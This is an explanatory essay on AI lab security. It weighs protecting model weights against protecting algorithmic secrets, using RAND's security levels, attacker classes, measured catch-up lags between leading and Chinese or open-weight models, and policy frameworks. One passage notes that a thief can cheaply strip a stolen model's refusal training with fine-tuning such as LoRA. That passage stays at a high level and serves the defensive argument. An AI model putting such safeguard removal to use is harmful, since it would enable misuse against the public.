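# What short catch-up times imply for AI lab security spending

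## What an AI lab can lose, and what it takes to protect it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold two kinds of asset that a competitor or a foreign government might want to steal. One is the model weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The other is the lab's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how that went into making the model. Protecting either one costs money and slows research down. Rivals now match the leading models within months, so whatever a lab protects will lose much of its exclusivity fairly soon anyway. Given this, people disagree about how a lab should divide its security effort. Some would protect the weights first, some would protect the secrets first, and some expect little from secrecy of either kind.

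### Weights, secrets and lag

A current AI model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Training tunes those values on huge quantities of data, and the resulting values are the model's weights. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took thousands of GPU-years of computing power (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and cost a reported $78 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. GPT-4's weights probably take up terabytes.

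Someone who steals the file doesn't need to repeat any of that work. Running the model takes suitable hardware, at a cost RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then remove the lab's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, pointed out in a conference talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and there is no point in guarding particular copies of such an open-weight model once anyone can download it.

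Algorithmic secrets, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, are unpublished methods and know-how that make training or running models better or cheaper. RAND's companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), sorts them into methods for designing and training a model, methods for improving it after the main training run, and methods for running it faster or more cheaply. It excludes data, compute and model weights. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements about which answers are better. Someone who stole that method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

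The benefit of a theft depends on the thief having chips, data and engineers, and it takes time to arrive. Uptake time is the number of months a rival needs to turn a stolen secret into a working model. For stolen weights, it is close to zero if the rival already has the hardware.

Distillation lets a developer gain from a stronger model without breaking into any system. The developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, among the methods behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Those models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute. A company can distil its own large model into a cheaper one, but it can also use a competitor's answers,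 which is why RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal a model includes distillation.

Lag, or catch-up time, is how long a lab takes to match a result its rival has already reached. If one lab's model first reaches a given score on a mathematics test in January and a rival's model reaches it in July, the rival has a six-month lag and the first lab has a six-month lead. Leads and lags depend on the rival and the ability being compared, so a lab can be a month ahead of one competitor and a year ahead of another.

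### Why weights can stay in one place and secrets cannot

Weights are defensible mainly because they are large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that people can't memorise weights or pass them on in conversation, as they can with algorithms and ideas. Very few people need to read the whole file, either. Most staff need only the model's answers, which they can get through an interface that never hands over the weights. So a lab can gather all copies onto a few servers and cap the rate at which data leaves them. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days of uninterrupted transmission. Sending out a ten-page description of a training method, at perhaps 50 kilobytes, would take under half a second.

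Labs have not always used this advantage. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops.

A lab can't protect its secrets by guarding a server, as it can with model weights, because the same training method exists in code on several developers' machines, a design document, a slide for the leadership, the company chat and the memories of a dozen people. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. A breach of that kind would not have yielded a terabyte of weights.

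Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. Four of them determine how hard it is to protect:

- its complexity and size
- how many people need access to it
- the medium it lives in
- its observability, meaning how much an outsider can infer from the finished product

For example, outsiders could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, but they may see no sign of a subtle training trick. The other two properties determine what the insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before a better method supersedes it or somebody else finds it independently. The advantage can last for weeks or years.

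Bulkier secrets are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between a secret's size and its value. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture underlying today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### RAND's two scales

Both RAND reports first define five classes of attacker operation by people, time and money, then describe what a lab would need to withstand each.

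| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
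| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each security level has the same number as the class of attacker it should stop. The standard is weaker at level 5, which requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most class 5 operations. Class 4 operations also matter, because RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of them a year.

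On the weight scale, the early steps mostly involve consolidating copies of the weights. At level 2, the weights are stored only on servers. At level 3, authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab runs an insider-threat programme. At level 4, hardware limits the outgoing data rate, and the lab adopts confidential computing, which shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. At level 5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use, and nobody approaches them unsupervised.

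In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve for the time being. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that level 5 is achievable today with proven technology for data centres that only run finished models, if operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such data centres for national security and emergency response. A lab that changes its code every day would find it much harder to accept fixed software.

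The insight scale begins with ordinary good practice. At level 1 a lab needs little beyond the protections it should already have for its weights, such as multi-factor login, encrypted disks and software that monitors important machines for intruders. At level 2 it also trains staff in security, follows a proper procedure when people leave, and limits access by role. Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, although at this level managers enforce the rule by habit and judgement.

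At level 3, the lab makes the rule formal. It classifies documents by sensitivity, divides its research into compartments with codewords, and uses software to control who can enter each one. It bans personal devices and removable drives from research work, screens new hires, and monitors staff behaviour for signs of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare these measures to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, and expect researchers to notice the constraints.

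At Level 4, staff need approval for foreign travel, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, must submit publications for review, and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and opening the most sensitive insights takes two people. Developers working on those insights cannot use AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. Losing those assistants would be a serious sacrifice at a lab where AI writes most of the code, unless the lab runs its own assistant inside the secure network.

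At level 5, the research moves into isolated, physically hardened facilities. Researchers need government clearance or an equivalent, and those in the most sensitive compartments can belong to only one. They cannot work on insights remotely, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one small request through these levels. Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher who prepares training data, wants to know how a new training recipe depends on the data it receives. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who supplies a summary. At level 3, a researcher cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised version, and the monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two compartments.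 At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the copy carries a hidden mark that would identify Chen as the recipient if the copy leaked. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrative office, two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on a storage device under a two-person rule.

This made-up case shows the drawback of security controls better than a list of them does. Each step leaves both the thief and Chen with less.

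### How far the two kinds of protection overlap

RAND built its security scale for insights on top of its scale for weights, so a lab can't choose cleanly between the two. To reach a given insight level, a lab first meets an appropriate weight level and then adds further measures. Of the 44 routes of attack in the insights report, 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The other six are new mainly because people can communicate an idea but not a terabyte of numbers. Protecting weights also protects some of a lab's secrets, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

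At levels 1 and 2, most of the money buys both kinds of protection at once, so it matters little in practice which comes first. The choice starts to matter at level 3 and becomes expensive at levels 4 and 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that holds its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. The reverse, insights at level 4 and weights at level 2, does not fit their scheme, because a lab that wants top protection for its secrets has to pay for strong weight security first. In RAND's terms, the lab is deciding whether to buy the extra layer for secrets.

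Labs seem to be close to facing that decision. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading labs were completing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few starting on level 4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3 in 2026. Neither estimate is based on a published audit.

A design for level 5 illustrates why protecting algorithmic secrets slows research more than protecting weights does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force that Thiergart co-leads, places the weights in small enclaves inside a wider research network. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively there. The wider network is also cut off from the outside world, but researchers and AI systems can try out new code quickly inside it. The most obstructive rules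 therefore apply only in a small area that most daily work never enters. But the algorithmic secrets are in the wider network, in the experiments themselves, and a lab cannot tighten the rules there without slowing the experiments.

### Slower research and long preparation

Money is a constraint at the highest security levels. Nevo, first author of RAND's report on model weights, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale level 5 data centres for the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. But for a lab in a close race, lost research speed is probably the larger worry. Nevo observed that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that do not. Thiergart went further, saying in a talk that the strict compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would slow AI labs down too much to be workable. Thiergart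 also described US security clearances as too slow for the industry, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

The upper levels also take years to prepare. Secure buildings need specialised construction and accreditation, vetting programmes need staff and legal groundwork, and chip makers need years to add new security features to their designs. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported in June 2024 that the measures RAND described for protecting model weights could take five years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Nevo recommended the same approach at the national level, developing the tools early and leaving open whether to use them.

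These preparation times are long compared with catch-up lags of a few months. If a lab waits until it has a secret worth a level 5 facility before building one, the secret will very likely lose its value before the facility is ready. The lab therefore has to guess now how valuable its secrets will be in several years. That guess also affects the construction plans. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's building standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, and which parts apply depends on whether the lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

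### What the experts agreed on

RAND tested its insight levels with 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker and how well the proposed defences would work. RAND adjusted the levels where the two ratings did not match.

The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. They also agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalizing them, and that the main danger comes from insiders, recruited staff, and employees who say too much at a conference or party. They disagreed about physical measures such as shielded and soundproofed rooms. Several participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought they were essential for defending against states.

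The sharpest dispute was about productivity. Neither side denied that strong security would greatly reduce productivity, or that it was necessary to stop a capable state. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the lost productivity in a particular lab's circumstances. RAND found a similar split in its interviews for the 2024 report. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces can ease that problem for weights by letting staff use a model without being able to copy it. They can't protect ideas in the same way, because a researcher has to learn an idea to use it.

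Almost all the participants were security specialists, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. They were better placed to judge what would stop an attacker than how much research a lab would lose, which is a reason for some caution here.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection or estimate how much damage the theft of any particular one would cause. A lab has to judge this for itself by weighing the harm an insight could enable, the state of the competition, the overall pace of AI development and the likelihood that others would discover the same thing independently. Short catch-up times are most relevant to the last factor, though a rival can also catch up by a different route without ever discovering the insight.

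## How long rivals take to match the leading models

Estimates of how far rivals trail the leading AI models range from about one to nine months. Part of that range reflects real differences between rivals and between the skills tested, but a good deal of it comes from the choice of method. For example, testers have put the same Chinese model both two and eight months behind.

### From test scores to months

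Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Raw scores are awkward to compare because some benchmarks are far harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this with item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

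The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a plain account of how the index works. Every model gets one number, its capability. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software adjusts all the numbers at once until the expected scores fit the actual ones as closely as possible. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

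Epoch AI converts the gap in points between Chinese and American models into a lag in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The time since then is that day's lag. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

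Epoch AI did a similar calculation for open-weight models against closed ones, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026. On 20 April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. No closed model had scored higher until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so the lag was five months. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

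This example ignores the uncertainty in the scores. To account for it, the group randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this rather generous rule, and would be six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The group's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag has grown slightly.

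Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight series largely cover the same companies. The open-weight lag can be shorter because releases from any country count, including American models such as Meta's Llama.

### The same models under other tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model was a simpler version of Epoch's, with a difficulty for each task but no slopes. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

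The difference comes mostly from tests that have private questions or that DeepSeek did not report. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, beating Opus 4.6 on all three. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed to independent measurements that show a roughly constant gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI did commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked tests to fit them, although the choice of set still matters. Its later findings also don't seem to fit an agenda of showing China falling behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the next leading Chinese model, released in June, level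 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, which implies lags of about six months and four months respectively.

The British government's AI Security Institute got similar numbers for cyber skills. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The newer gap was somewhat longer on exercises in which a model must take many steps to get through a simulated network. In October 2026, after further closed releases, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

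Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, setting off a lively argument about whether China had caught up. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list. It ranked third in the world on a popular index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Using that index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the leading models.

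The same analyst then used the first independent results to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index, and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The Artificial Analysis index also produces shorter lags for other Chinese models. Using that index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, about a quarter of CAISI's figure.

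In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were probably four to eight months behind the leading models across a broad set of skills. Lags of one or two months appear when the tests are narrower or the developer picks them. By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

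### Why score gaps and month gaps disagree

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller than a gap in months. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The two claims are compatible because one is a percentage and the other is a length of time.

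A rival's lag in months is roughly its gap in points divided by the number of points the leaders gain each month. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points, or about seven months of progress at that rate. At six points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, the same gap would be 16 months. So if the leaders speed up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability.

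Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, with 1,503 points on a leaderboard. The lead had been 0.4% in February 2025. These percentages can mislead because leaderboard ratings of this kind have an arbitrary zero. If the organisers subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the ranking would stay the same but the 2.7% lead would grow to more than 8%.

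Percentages of questions answered correctly have a real zero, but they bunch together near the top. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more in the mathematics contests, but on CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. A single strong release can also change a percentage gap quickly. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year.

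Neither kind of number shows what a rival's model still can't do. In a joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models try to build working attacks on the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. While such a gap lasts, a lead of a few months can mean that only the leading models have a dangerous skill.

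### The leading American labs

The leading American labs are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. For each of four models that topped Epoch AI's index, the table shows how long it was until each of the other two labs had a public model within one point. The times are calculated from Epoch's published scores and release dates.

| Leading model | Released | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
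|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | – | about 2 months | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 3.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 days | – | 2.6 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | – | 14 days | same day |

The scores have error margins of several points, so the shortest catch-up times are effectively ties. Catch-up times still fell over the period, from months to a few weeks at most. For an American lab mainly worried about domestic rivals, keeping almost any secret protects a lead of weeks to a few months.

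A company can also catch up suddenly. Until April 2026, Meta's best model on the index was Llama 4 Maverick, which left the company about a year and a half behind the leaders. Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April, scored within a point of where the leaders had been two months earlier.

### Catching up on a single advance

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, without publishing the training method. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, 77 days later, on 28 November. DeepSeek released R1 after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. R1 outscored o1-mini on the index but scored below the full version of o1, released in December 2024.

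Rivals have taken longer to match general levels of ability. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4. No Chinese model passed the score of o3, released in April 2025, until Kimi K2.5 did in late January 2026, a little over nine months later. Two Chinese models passed GPT-5's score on 20 April 2026, eight and a half months after its release.

One of those two was Kimi K2.6, the model that was five months behind in the earlier example. Both figures are right because they measure different things. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). The best public scores stayed close to GPT-5's for more than three months after its release, and the backward-looking gap is counted only from the end of that period. Almost all published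 gaps are backward-looking.

The forward-looking gap matters more for security, because someone who steals a lab's newest model doesn't have to wait to catch up to it. This gap is also harder to know because it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 projected how long Moonshot and Z.ai would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, a very capable model that Anthropic announced in April. The central estimates were 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement, nearly double the backward-looking lag in the same analysis. The range across the two companies was 6.6 to 12.5 months.

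The reasoning models suggest that an idea can spread in two to four months, while matching a leading model's overall ability takes eight or more. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single advance that was easy to notice. Rivals may take far longer to find a subtler method, and if they reached the same score another way, the index would not show that they lacked it.

### Hidden models and friendly tests

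All these lags compare models that the public can use or that outsiders have at least tested. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. According to Anthropic's documentation, its staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Claude Fable 5, a public model of about the same level, came out only in June, so a lag measured from public releases would start three and a half months late.

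Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so this error partly cancels, but probably not completely. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add about another month to the true gap.

Benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, partly because developers can train specifically for public ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for the public ones. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as lying between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Benchmarks also become outdated. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that each benchmark is designed to distinguish the models of its time and stops doing so once developers have improved their models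 until nearly all of them score well. A comparison that relies on old benchmarks will therefore show followers catching up even if the leaders have moved on to harder tasks.

Both problems suggest that the real lag is longer than the published one, perhaps by a few months.

### The measured lags already include leaks

These figures come from a period when the leading labs' secrets did not all stay secret, which is the most serious problem with using them to plan security. One insider informally estimated that for much of that time the leading labs were only at the second or third of RAND's five security levels. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages. The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News, and Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced such copying to Chinese labs.

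The measured lag is therefore what remains after rivals have had whatever help they got:

measured lag = lag without leaks or copying − months gained from leaks and copying

The time rivals take to catch up doesn't show how much leaks and copying helped them. Suppose the measured lag is four months. If rivals working entirely alone would have needed five months, leaks and copying saved them one, and even the best security would have helped the leader very little. If they would have needed 12, leaks and copying saved them eight. People who argue that secrets aren't worth guarding because rivals catch up in months are assuming something like the first case, which the lag alone doesn't establish.

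There are only a few weak hints about which account is closer to the truth. scaling01 found that Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American labs' since some point between August and October 2025, even though the Chinese labs have less computing power and weaker models to help with research. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but the Chinese labs could also be gaining because following is easier than leading, or because they train for what the index tests. The analyst also chose the two fastest-rising Chinese labs for the comparison, and admits that it gives a poor estimate of when the distillation began.

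Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That crackdown may already be providing a better test of whether copying has kept the lag short. If the lag grows after labs make copying harder, that would be some evidence that it has. However, export controls on chips are also among the pressures and could be the cause instead.

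Even a good estimate of how long rivals would need to catch up on their own would overstate the lag that security can achieve. Rivals learn partly from published papers, staff who change jobs and the products themselves, and security can't stop all of this. A well-protected lab could hope for a lag somewhere between the measured one and the one that would exist without any leaks or copying.

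## The case for protecting model weights first

How much of its lead a lab can keep depends on which assets it can protect. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, thinks a lab can protect its most capable weights but not most of its algorithmic secrets. He was responding to people who expect sophisticated states to steal whatever they like, or who think that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

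Brundage grants that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, so a lab can't accept a security measure that halves its research speed or makes its researchers leave for a rival. Short leads are therefore part of the case for protecting weights first, because a lab that can tolerate only a little friction should accept it where it adds the most protection.

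### Why weights come first

The argument for protecting weights first starts with how quickly a thief can use them. Stolen weights are useful at once, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone who can train a model with it.

Many potential thieves could never afford to develop a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND's third class of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates, spends at most $1 million on an operation. If such a group stole a method for training large models more cheaply, it could only sell it. But it could probably afford to run a stolen model. A two-terabyte model would need the memory of about 15 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, and a group could rent that many. So weights should attract more kinds of thief than secrets do, including people who want the model for crime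 or terrorism rather than to compete with the lab.

Someone who steals a model's weights can get around the lab's safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous abilities remain in the weights. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how an attacker can expose them cheaply with a little more training, using methods such as LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The model's other abilities stay largely intact. A lab can close the account of a customer who asks for help with a bioweapon, but it can't see how a stolen copy is used or recall it.

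This step is weaker for a model that never learned the dangerous material, and leaving that material out of the training data does seem to work better than adding safeguards afterwards. But leaving it out is probably a poor solution for hacking, because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the best models may already rival some of the most sophisticated human hackers. It considers a similar jump in biology plausible within six to twelve months, and warns that stolen weights could then contribute to new pandemics.

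Finally, a lab can realistically defend its weights. Brundage compares them to the private keys that underpin secure websites. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, but hardly anyone handles them, and the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe. They can do this because a key stays in one place and everyone else relies on it through a narrow interface. Labs can protect weights the same way, and weights are also harder to steal because they are much larger than keys.

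In Brundage's sketch of a well-protected data centre, several people have to approve any transfer of weights out of the building. Equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only certain kinds of query and answer, up to a daily volume, and anything else triggers a review. Well-funded testers keep trying to break in. The lab can adjust the protection to how sensitive a model is.

Secrets are hard to protect because people can easily remember them and pass them on. Brundage suspects that protecting a large fraction of them would cost too much, although some are probably worth guarding for a while.

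Brundage also argues that secrets matter only because they help people make better weights or use them more effectively, and that people apply them on hardware that governments can control fairly easily. This is less convincing because a rival with its own chips can use a stolen method to train its own weights, which the leader's weight security cannot prevent. The argument is stronger for thieves who have few chips.

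RAND (2024) also put weights first after comparing them with other parts of an AI system. The weights combine the results of the lab's compute, data and algorithmic improvements, so a thief who has them can do without all three. A model's architecture is harder to contain, for the same reasons as other secrets, and training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the lab never fully controlled it. However, RAND used this comparison to decide what to study. It called the other components crucial too but left them outside the report, so its focus on weights does not show that stolen secrets do less harm.

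At least one leading lab has said it set its priorities this way. In late 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that almost half of the job was protecting the file containing the weights, which received more of the company's security resources than anything else. Clinton said the company worried less about its intellectual property than about powerful models reaching criminals, terrorists or hostile states. Anthropic had about 300 employees and much weaker models then, so the interview is evidence of how the company reasoned at that point but not of how it divides its budget now.

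More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth. None of the top ten is specifically about keeping research ideas secret, although several would help with that, including the top one, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

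### What companies and governments have asked for

Early commitments by AI companies mostly concern weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties security to how dangerous a model is. For the third danger level, the original policy required that attackers without state backing be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states be able to steal them only at significant expense. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in protection for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", though it also mentioned keeping source code under its control. Meta promised to restrict access to its unreleased weights to staff who needed it for their jobs.

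According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework like Anthropic's more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them.

California has made some of this compulsory. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The law doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop.

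SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company could apparently lose its best model to a foreign government without having to report the theft under that heading. The law's provisions on trade secrets mainly let companies redact them from published documents, and don't require anyone to protect them.

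The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to protecting them against theft and unauthorised release. They must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and external attackers without state backing. The Code's more specific measures focus on unreleased weights, and it has no comparable set for training methods. The AI Act is a little broader, as one of its explanatory recitals lists algorithms alongside weights, servers and datasets as things a developer could secure.

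These rules support the weights-first position on public safety grounds. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a thief can do harm with a stolen model straight away. Lawmakers also have less reason to make companies guard their trade secrets, since companies already have a commercial interest in doing so. But a lab that is mainly worried about a competitor can't use these rules to decide what to protect.

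### Stolen weights age too

The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. An exemption like this could apply quite soon after a model's release. In one projection, the leading Chinese developers, who mostly publish their weights, match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after its announcement.

An obvious objection to protecting weights first is that if an equally capable model will be free to download in nine months, a thief gains at most nine months by stealing the current one. A lab could spend years building the strongest defences and get only a short delay for each model it protects.

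Brundage replies that there will always be some weights worth protecting very well. By the time rivals match today's best model, the lab will have a better one, which the same secure data centre can then protect. Some weights may also stay sensitive after rivals catch up in general ability. If a government trains a model on classified documents, for example, a rival with an equally capable model would still have reason to steal it.

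This is a good argument for developing the technology to protect weights. Brundage treats whether any particular model's weights deserve protection as a separate question. The argument gives less support for putting weights ahead of secrets, because there will presumably always be some secrets worth protecting too.

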